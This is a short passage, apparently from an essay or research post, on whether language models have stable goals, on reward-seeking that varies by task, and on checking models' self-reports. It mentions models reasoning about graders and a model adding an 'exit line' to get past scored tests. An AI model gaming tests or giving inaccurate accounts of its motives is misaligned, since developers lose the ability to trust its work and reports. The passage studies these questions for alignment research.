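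A model may have no stable goal to report. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They suggest that a model could try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. A model that says "I wanted the point" might then be right about its goal in the date task and wrong about its goal in conversation. If asked what it wants in general, a sincere model would probably still give a single answer, though no single answer would be accurate.

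The developers could ask a narrower question, such as whether the model would have added the exit line if nothing had been scoring the tests. Its answer would be a prediction, which they could check by running the task without scoring the tests. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that many such predictions would be wrong. But even a wrong prediction made in good faith would show the developers where the model's account of itself is inaccurate.
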